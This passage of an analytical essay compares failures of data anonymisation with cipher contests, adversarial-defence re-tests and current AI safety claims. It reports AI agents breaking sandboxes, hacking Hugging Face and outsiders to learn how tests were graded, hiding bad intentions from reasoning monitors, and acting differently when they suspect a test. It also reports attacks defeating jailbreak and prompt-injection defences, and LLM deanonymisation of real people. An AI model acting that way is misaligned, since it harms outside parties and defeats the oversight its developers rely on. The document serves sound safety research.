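One approach was to use accounts whose owners were known. Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, link to their LinkedIn page from their profile. The team removed the link, the name and other direct identifiers from a copy of each account, then tested whether large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could work out whose it was. The team could check the models' answers against the original links.

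The other was to split a Reddit user's history in two and treat the halves as separate accounts. In one test, the halves came from different film communities. In another, they came from before and after a one-year gap, so that comments on the same news events wouldn't reveal the match. This produced thousands of pairs known to match, without anyone having to learn a user's name.

Both designs make the task easier than in real life. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and the team warns that these accounts, even after editing, are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. Two halves of one account are also probably more alike than someone's main account and a secret second one.

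### Results on Hacker News and Reddit

The system searched the web for the owners of 338 edited Hacker News accounts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. It thus correctly named 67 percent of its targets (its recall), and 90 percent of its answers were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The team then ran larger tests without web searches. In one, the system had to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For comparison, the team adapted the Netflix method to details such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table shows recall when each method answered only as often as it could while keeping 99 percent of its answers right:

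| Test | Accounts searched | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit, split by film community | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, split by date | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

The 0.1 percent figure makes the older method look slightly worse than it was. The method ranked the right account first for 5.1 percent of the LinkedIn profiles, still far below 45 percent, but it couldn't reliably distinguish its correct top choices from its wrong ones.

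The film test was hard because nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both halves. At 90 percent precision, the system identified 3.1 percent of those users, but 48.1 percent of users with ten or more films in common. So people who post rarely may still be hard to identify.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their measured recall is probably higher than the system would achieve on ordinary accounts, but argue that it should not make wrong guesses any more often. Even if that is true, its precision would fall. If it tried 338 users who were more careful, and named 23 correctly instead of 226 while still giving 25 wrong names, more than half its answers would be wrong.

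A similar problem affects the team's most striking estimate, that if only 1 in 10,000 of the accounts the attack tried had a match, it would still find 9 percent of those matches at 90 percent precision. To be that precise, it could give a false match for only about one in a million of the accounts that had none, and the team tested just 5,000 such accounts. If the false-match rate were 1 in 5,000, precision would be about 4 percent. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about an attacker who has reason to think the target is among the accounts searched than about one who tries strangers' accounts indiscriminately.

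### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project, and an unusual project can be a quasi-identifier if the scientist has published it.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to match the 24 transcripts that seemed to mention published work to particular publications, and succeeded with six. Some of the publications were dissertations with a single author, which identified the scientist, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the possibilities. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some participants had reason to object to being identified, because they had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts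 about their own technical skills.

Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their system named 11, but two of the names conflicted with details in the transcripts, so they judged nine to be correct. Neither team had a list of the scientists' real names, so both totals depend on the researchers' own checking.

These rates don't apply to the other interviews. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify all 1,250 interviewees and found convincing matches for 43, or 3.4 percent. They couldn't check these against the interviewees' true identities either, so they also wrote 822 artificial interviews with the help of a language model, basing each on a real person who had linked on Reddit to web pages about themselves. The best systems correctly identified 47 to 48 percent of these people.

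Wen and Li then tested the traditional remedy by masking names and similar details in a sample of the artificial transcripts that could already be identified. At least one system could still identify 85.3 percent of the sample. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the systems' average accuracy. The people in these transcripts all had an unusual amount of information about them online, so masking might protect others better.

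When Li reported the first matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that what people said "won't be personally attributed to you", which some participants could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity. Anthropic clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page and, as of 8 January 2026, had done nothing further.

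### Two studies of clinical notes

Hospitals also hold large amounts of free text, and under HIPAA they can share it once they remove the listed identifiers. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what the remaining text reveals. They ran standard de-identification software on 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, then trained a small language model to infer six things about each patient or note: sex, borough, type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note.

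The model inferred sex correctly more than 99.7 percent of the time. It scored 59 at inferring the borough from the diagnosis alone, 78 from the de-identified note and 83 from the original, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. So the software had removed fairly little of the information in the notes about where patients lived.

To turn these inferences into a name, Jiang's simulated attacker picked at random from the people who matched them on a complete list of the hospital's patients. Few outsiders could get such a list, and even with it the attacker found the right patient at most 0.34 percent of the time. That is about 37 times the success rate of an attacker who always guessed the most common values. It is also about 26 times the rate in the US health department's earlier test of Safe Harbor data, but the attacker in that test had only a marketing list.

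Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34 percent to all 278 million urban Americans and warn that over 800,000 people could be exposed. This doesn't follow, because in a larger population many more people would share the same six details. On the other hand, the model was small and dated from 2018, and the attack ignored other details in the notes that could have narrowed the search, such as a rare illness or an unusual hobby.

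The second study reached a much more reassuring conclusion. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 programs that detect names and other identifiers, and replaced whatever any of them flagged with a realistic substitute. The combined programs missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person in 400 German hospital discharge letters. They also flagged about 13 percent of the non-identifying text. In a newsletter post about the work, Maier (2026) wrote that, with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe".

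The evidence for this is good on missed names and weak on everything else. The team had inserted the names into letters that were already de-identified, so the programs weren't looking for names that doctors had typed. The method also left dates in place. The team then tried to link letters about the same patient by comparing the words around each name. This found the right patient only 2.73 percent of the time in the unaltered letters and did no better than guessing after the replacement, so the replacement had very little to prevent. Maier and colleagues themselves say that the low figure reflects the letters more than the protection.

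Stronger evidence came from 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron. The same attack picked the right person 72 percent of the time before the replacement and 0.9 percent afterwards, or 3.9 percent if the attacker could train on examples. Random guessing would be right about 0.03 percent of the time. The protection was substantial, although the programs had also flagged 38 percent of the non-identifying text.

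The two clinical studies are compatible because Maier's team measured whether software could find the names, and Jiang's team measured what a note reveals without them. Even if software finds every name in a letter, a neighbour could still recognise the patient from the rest of the text. Neither team let a language model search the web to identify patients from real clinical notes, though this kind of attack worked on the scientists' interviews.

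### The fall in cost

Most of these attacks used clues that had always been in the text. Lermen and colleagues write that their models rely on "the same signals that a skilled investigator would recognize", and that what has changed is the cost. Paleka and colleagues compared AI agents with professional investigators, using volunteers who agreed to be investigated. On intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, the agents did as well at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read an AI-written dossier on themselves rated it highly accurate and estimated that a person would have needed a median of 30 hours to produce it.

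Re-identifying people also takes less skill than it used to. Li's attack on the interviews worked about as well with ordinary chatbots as with specially written software. A court applying the Illinois test of whether the general public could identify anyone would have to decide differently about those transcripts.

But a lower cost doesn't explain everything. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The conference had never made the reviews or the reviewers' names public. One member of the team had co-chaired the conference's programme and so could check the answers. This member ran the test alone, and the others never saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 55 percent of the time from a single review, with no web access and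 no list of candidates.

A person might recognise a close colleague's reviews, but hardly anyone could know the writing of all 3,342 reviewers. Rocher and colleagues had found that identifying people by writing style was much less accurate in groups this large. The new models probably use subject matter as well as style, but even so, no investigator could have matched this result on any realistic budget.

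The models can do this only with writers whose work they have probably seen in training. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly named who wrote 92 percent of the stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown writers. Maier and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in published court judgments. When they replaced a person's name with a neutral label, a language model could still pick the right name 34 percent of the time from a list of ten. When they used a false name instead, the model did little better than chance, apparently because the false name interfered with its memory of the case. People who have published a lot can't easily undo this exposure, since deleting their old writing from the web doesn't remove it from models already trained on it.

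## Comparison cases: ciphers and defences for AI models

People who draw lessons from anonymisation for other techniques have usually picked it because experts lost confidence in it, and this limits what they can learn from it. Suppose that 20 of 100 protective techniques fail, and that all 20 had commercial backers and few independent testers. Those traits would not explain why these 20 failed and the other 80 didn't if the 80 had just as many backers and just as few testers. To find out, we have to look at the successes too, ideally in a group that somebody listed before anyone knew which members would fail.

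Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers routinely attack one another's work, and both fields have groups of this kind.

### The contest for quantum-resistant ciphers

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secret connection or check each other's digital signatures. The oldest system in wide use, RSA, dates from 1978 and relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same job with shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer would break both, so in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a contest to replace them. Designers submitted 82 candidates in November 2017, and NIST accepted 69. Schneier's *NIST’s Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* compared such contests to demolition derbies, because the entrants spend a few years attacking each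 other's designs.

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of the 69 entries had since been broken. He included the whole list partly to avoid choosing cases that would give an interesting result. He called an entry broken if a published attack on its smallest version took less work than finding a key for AES-128, a standard cipher. NIST had set that amount of work as the minimum.

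| Group of entries | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

In 20 of the 33 cases, researchers had demonstrated the attack or it took hardly any computing. Others failed only in theory. Bernstein estimated that the entry EMBLEM missed NIST's minimum by a factor of at least 128, but breaking it could still take 2^136 operations, which no computer could carry out. Cryptographers give up on a design that misses its target, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. HIPAA's standard of "very small" risk sets no comparable target that a file could miss.

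NIST kept 10 of the 12 entries that were later broken. By Bernstein's calculation, someone choosing at random would have had less than a 1 percent chance of doing so badly. He suspects that NIST preferred fast designs, and that fast designs tend to be weaker. But the calculation treats the failures as independent, and he acknowledges that they weren't. One line of attack broke four related entries and another broke two that had merged, so the ten failures came from about six discoveries. The entries NIST kept may also have attracted more attackers than those it dropped. Bernstein had designs in the contest and has long criticised how NIST ran it.

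He found that a quarter of the designs that survived the first round of public attack were broken within the next five years. That count is harder to dispute than his explanation for it.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the final round. Its designers had already enlarged its parameters slightly after other researchers improved an attack. Ward Beullens then found new attacks that made the smallest version about a million times easier to break, and the designers defended it again. In February 2022, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) described an attack that recovered a secret key from the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours. Each try took about three and a half hours and had roughly a 1 in 15 chance of working. Beullens estimated that the enlarged version would take about 256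 times as much work, or a year and a half on the same laptop. According to IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop*, this attack kept Rainbow from being among the winners that NIST announced on 5 July 2022.

On the same day NIST advanced another scheme, SIKE, to a fourth round for further study. SIKE's underlying method dated from 2011, so researchers had had 11 years to attack it. A few weeks later Castryck and Decru broke the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core, an attack they later presented at a conference as *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023). Follow-up work soon recovered a secret from a much larger version in 11 seconds, so larger keys didn't help. The attack relied on extra information that SIKE's users had to publish alongside their keys, and on a theorem from the 1990s, so anyone who had connected the two could have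 broken SIKE years earlier.

The cryptographer Jonathan Katz, quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, noted that three of NIST's four winners also rested on fairly new assumptions, and urged caution. Alagic, Bros and colleagues report that NIST has since chosen one more encryption scheme, HQC, from the fourth round to diversify its standards, so that a single mathematical discovery is less likely to break them all.

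Rainbow and SIKE were both broken before NIST had standardised either, whereas GIC had already released its hospital records when Sweeney tested them. But although public attacks had removed many weak designs by June 2022, they hadn't shown that the remaining ones were strong. SIKE still looked about as sound as its surviving rivals at that point.

### Withdrawing confidence in an orderly way

Cryptographers expect to retire their ciphers. Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) recounts how the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015, it told those who hadn't moved not to spend much on doing so, because quantum-resistant ciphers were coming. NIST published the first of these as standards in 2024.

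The withdrawal of HAWK, a signature scheme, in 2026 was almost a model of its kind. HAWK had reached the third round of a later NIST contest when two Anthropic researchers found that an attacker could recover its keys by solving a smaller problem than anyone had thought necessary (Straznickas and Weis, 2026, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) credits Anthropic's model Claude with helping to find the attack. HAWK's designers helped to check the attack, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that they withdrew the scheme on 29 July after confirming that the attack about halved the size of the hardest step. The work in that step grows exponentially with its size, so halving the size cuts the work to roughly its square root.

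HAWK is a lattice scheme, and so are most of NIST's new standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. On 16 November, two weeks before publication, Anthropic showed further results on lattices to outside cryptographers who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says the main attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The group expected someone to improve the attack soon, but still advised organisations to continue moving to the new ciphers. It also told them to choose the highest security level they could support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly.

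CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. El Emam's team had no such record of failed attempts when it reviewed re-identification attacks.

A more serious announcement followed on 2 December, when three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant ciphers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and withheld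 their methods. They also moved up their own switch to the newer standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

NIST (2026) had said two days earlier that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It was referring to results "reported by Anthropic", probably the published lattice papers, so its statement may not cover the secret findings. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which made those findings, say they don't affect the newer standards either.

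Outsiders have had to guess which ciphers are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) used the NSA's advice to infer that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the web uses, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA still accepts RSA with long enough keys, which suggested to Bellovin that AI has made no progress on factoring.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that none of this is orderly, because organisations can't decide what to fix first if nobody will tell them what is broken. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while a former NSA official said they were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade will take down important systems. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies'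 AI research on cryptography and wanted to see any future findings first.

In the Illinois cancer case, sealing Sweeney's method could only delay an attack on the data. Here, the delay gives the owners of weak systems time to replace them, which they can do because NIST had started looking for replacements ten years earlier, for a different reason. Hospitals had nothing to switch to when Sweeney found Weld's records.

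Replacing a cipher protects only future messages. An adversary who has recorded old ones can decrypt them later, so those messages are as hard to protect as a published file. Bellovin points out that this matters more to the NSA, which has secrets to keep for 75 years, than to someone worried about their shopping history. A medical record is somewhere in between.

Bernstein trusts the new standards less than NIST does. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, he recalled that a 2010 paper had estimated that breaking one size of lattice would take about 2^150 operations. Later papers each reduced the number somewhat, until the true figure was far lower. He therefore wants to keep elliptic curves as a second layer, so that an attacker has to break both. If Valsorda has guessed right, that layer is less useful now than when Bernstein wrote in June, though it still does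 no harm.

Valsorda is more reassured, because AI companies have evidently been attacking the new standards and the lattice result seems to be the best they found. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the companies tried, which CIRG asked them to publish, among other things.

### Defences for image classifiers

Image classifiers are programs that label pictures, and an attacker can make them mislabel a picture with changes too small for people to notice. Many researchers have published defences, and others have tested those defences again with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Such attacks are the normal standard in cryptography, where designers have assumed since the 1880s that the attacker knows how the system works.

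In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. All nine had been presented as secure against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a mathematical proof. They defeated six completely and one partly. Those seven had passed their original tests because of a shared fault. The usual tests follow the model's gradient, which indicates how changing each pixel would affect the answer. The defences made the gradient useless as a guide, so the tests missed harmful changes that were still possible.

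Two years later Carlini, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues defeated all 13 newer defences they examined. By then most designers knew they should test their defences with adaptive attacks and had tried to, but their attacks were too weak. A designer who hopes a defence will work may stop looking for attacks once a few have failed.

InstaHide, a scheme from 2020, had more in common with anonymisation. It was meant to let hospitals and others train a model on private pictures without revealing them. It blended each picture with several others and then randomly flipped the signs of the pixel values. Its designers called this encryption, and it won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. At about the same time, Carlini and another group of colleagues recovered recognisable copies of the private pictures in a challenge the designers had set. The designers had never defined precisely what an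 attacker should be unable to learn. They had shown that the blended pictures looked unrecognisable and that certain attacks failed, which is roughly how sellers of synthetic data test their products.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face two related kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model working for somebody else will follow them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences against one or the other. Most had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for example, let through as few as 1 percent of a standard set of attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2 percent. The table shows results for nine of the twelve:

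| Type of defence | Example | Attacks that succeeded in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

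The original tests had two main weaknesses. Many designers reused fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models, and some had built their defences using similar examples. Others ran general-purpose attack software with little computing power and didn't adapt it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues let automated attackers learn from each failure, and held an online contest with more than 500 people. In one set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, and at least one person succeeded in every case.

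Because the attackers could keep trying, the percentages are closer to the share of tasks on which they eventually succeeded than to the chance that a single attempt works. The team also assumed plenty of computing power, since it was testing whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. So the results refute any claim that these defences stop a determined attacker, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary misuse succeeds. The team still thinks filters are worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. It was less positive about extra instructions, since the same types of attack worked with and without them.

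Nasr and colleagues defeated all 12 defences they tested, but they chose them to cover a range of techniques, not at random, so the result doesn't show that every defence fails. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the products they defeated, Model Armor, is Google's.

### Which techniques kept their standing

The two image defences that Athalye's team could not defeat both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it to label the altered pictures correctly. The best-known version, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, correctly labelled 87 percent of unaltered small pictures and about 46 percent of altered ones. An ordinary model labels more of the unaltered pictures correctly but almost none of the altered ones. Stronger attacks have since lowered the 46 percent by only a few points. But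 Nasr and colleagues note that this method protects only against the kinds of attack used in training, and that training on a fixed list of old attacks doesn't provide this protection.

Certified methods come with a proof. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues had a program classify many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and take a majority vote. A small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so if the vote is lopsided enough, no small change can reverse it. An earlier version of the idea came directly from differential privacy.

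However, the proof covers very little. Cohen's team could guarantee the right answer for only 49 percent of the pictures in a large collection, and only against changes up to a certain total size. Spread evenly over a typical picture, the largest such change would shift each colour value by about a third of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. The guarantee does not cover larger changes or slight rotations. A similar limit is also hard to set for text, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

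The defences that lasted came with more modest claims than the ones that failed, and those claims specified the kind of attack covered. A precise claim isn't enough, though. SIKE failed even though its designers had specified how much computing an attack should require, and k-anonymity failed despite its exact definition. Long scrutiny isn't enough either, since SIKE had 11 years of it and the elliptic curves it was built on had decades.

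A proof that covers every attacker in a stated class is more durable than a record of failed attacks. A new attack can't overturn the proof, although mistakes in the software can undo the protection, as Stadler's team found, and the proof may cover too little to be useful. Ciphers and adversarial training have no such proof. People trust them because capable attackers who knew the design have tried and failed, but a successful attack can end that trust within a week. Such trust is reasonable if someone is still attacking the technique and its users can replace it.

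Most anonymised files had neither kind of support. They relied on guesses about attackers, testers had little to gain, and nobody could replace a published file. These differences come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are suggestive at best. Nearly half of the 69 entries in the cipher contest also failed, so failure alone doesn't make anonymisation unusual. Most of those that failed did so within about a year, before anyone had written them into law.

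## Current AI safety claims set against the anonymisation record

AI companies now publish assessments of how dangerous their own models are. These are the nearest equivalent in AI safety to Netflix's assurances about its ratings file, although they are far longer and more cautious. Six features of the anonymisation record are worth looking for in them. Data holders set aside theoretical warnings, assumed that attackers were weak, and did most of the testing themselves. They gained legal or commercial relief by calling data anonymous, dismissed early re-identifications as atypical, and responded to each new attack with another patch. Techniques that turned out well may have had some of these features too, so finding them in AI safety wouldn't prove that its methods will fail.

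### Safety that depends on limited models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the models the company had built up to July. One section covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument is a chain of hedged claims. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong hidden capabilities, and "very unlikely" that severe misalignment runs through all of a model's behaviour without anyone noticing. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

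These claims depend on one another. A model with strong hidden capabilities might also behave well in the tests for misalignment and get past the monitors meant to limit the damage, so a mistake about capabilities would weaken several of the claims at once.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section of Anthropic's report in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than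 the public evidence suggested. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and used only the internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's argument but not its models.

METR had given a similar reason a year earlier. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of sabotage by two Claude models as very low. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), citing experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. Two other METR reviews covered the risk that models automate research and development. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the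 risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| Anthropic's report | Danger | Anthropic's rating | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Sabotage | Very low, not fully negligible | Agreed, partly because capabilities were limited |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence |
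| August 2026 | Misalignment | Low | Agreed, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed, but the models may have crossed the warning threshold |

In the May review, METR relied partly on the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. US statisticians used the same kind of evidence in 1977, when they advertised for victims of disclosure and found none. This evidence is stronger in METR's case, because people would probably notice if a model automated a field of research, whereas a patient might never learn that someone had read her file.

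Limited capability protects people much as practical obscurity did. A model that can't carry out a long plan can't do much damage with one, whatever its aims, but this protection lasts only until a more capable model replaces it. A hospital couldn't stop other people from publishing new databases, whereas Anthropic decides when to train a stronger model and can measure it before using it widely. However, measuring is getting harder. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to be very informative.

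Anthropic's case rests partly on weak models, but it also cites its experience with training processes designed adversarially to see whether they produce misalignment that its methods would miss. This is closer to how cryptographers work than anything most data holders did. But Anthropic concludes from it only that hidden, severe misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

### Models that suspect a test

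Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In one of its tests, the company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test.

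The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent may be a real improvement, or it may partly reflect Mythos 5.2 getting better at recognising tests. The 96 percent comes from a different set of tests, and a model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. But if only the other 4 percent of cases show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, a tester needs about 300 such cases with no failures to show with 95 percent confidence that it then misbehaves less than 1 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Getting 300 would mean running about 7,500 cases in total. This also assumes that the model always writes down its suspicions.

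Researchers can instead try to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in an artificial scenario. When Anthropic suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

METR (2026) had already raised the problem in March 2026, when it reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

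An AI model can behave differently when it is being tested, a problem with no equivalent in the anonymisation record. Data holders assumed attackers would be weak, but the hospital file Sweeney examined did not change because she was examining it. Developers also can't rely entirely on monitoring models in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

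### Old warnings and new repairs

Researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour before any model showed it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training a model for one goal could give it another, and that a capable model might then behave well during training so that its developers wouldn't change it. They had an argument rather than a theorem like Dinur and Nissim's, and at the time nobody could test it on a real model.

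AI companies have certainly read Hubinger, whereas policymakers may never have read Fellegi or Dalenius. Hubinger works at Anthropic and helped write the internal review of its 2025 sabotage report. The August 2026 report also lists test awareness among its limitations. But companies may not act on a warning they know about. US statisticians knew in 1978 that detailed files were full of unique records, and agencies went on releasing them.

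Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave a more specific warning about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), they found that if they penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, it learned to hide them and often misbehaved anyway. They advised developers not to penalise reasoning in this way. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that some of its training had exposed models' reasoning to grading, and the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the amount "quite a lot".

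Serial patching is most obvious in the defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. Developers had trained several of them on known attacks. Companies' overall plans are less vulnerable to this criticism. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protection after release. A new attack on one layer doesn't defeat the others unless they share a weakness. They might share one if a model recognises tests and also hides its reasoning.

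Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has changed direction twice since 2025. A language model's neurons are numbers that rise and fall as it processes text. The standard view was that most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore built sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that try to separate the concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the neuron values x as a combination of features f(i), and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

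|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |f(i)|

Here x̂ is the copy of x rebuilt from the features. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept that people can understand, such as deception.

Google DeepMind published more than 400 sparse autoencoders for other researchers in July 2024. In March 2025 its interpretability team reported, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, that sparse autoencoders were worse at recognising prompts with harmful intent than a much simpler method, the linear probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the neuron values, with weights learned from labelled examples. It also did better on kinds of prompt missing from the examples, which matters because a developer can't collect every kind in advance. The team cut back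 its research on sparse autoencoders, though it still thought them useful for exploring what a model had learned.

In late 2026, two groups questioned the standard view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative values separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

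This episode is more like ordinary science than like the repairs to k-anonymity. Google DeepMind's team published the unfavourable results for its own method, and no law or company guarantee depended on it. But it shows how a technique can become popular because its output looks meaningful, before anyone compares it with a simple alternative on a practical task. Sellers of synthetic data made a similar mistake when they judged privacy by how different the new records looked.

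### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the test was being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, while security specialists mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

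Anthropic gave the second kind of explanation for its own incidents, in which Claude had hacked outsiders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a critic who says the company told Congress in a letter that a configuration mistake explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

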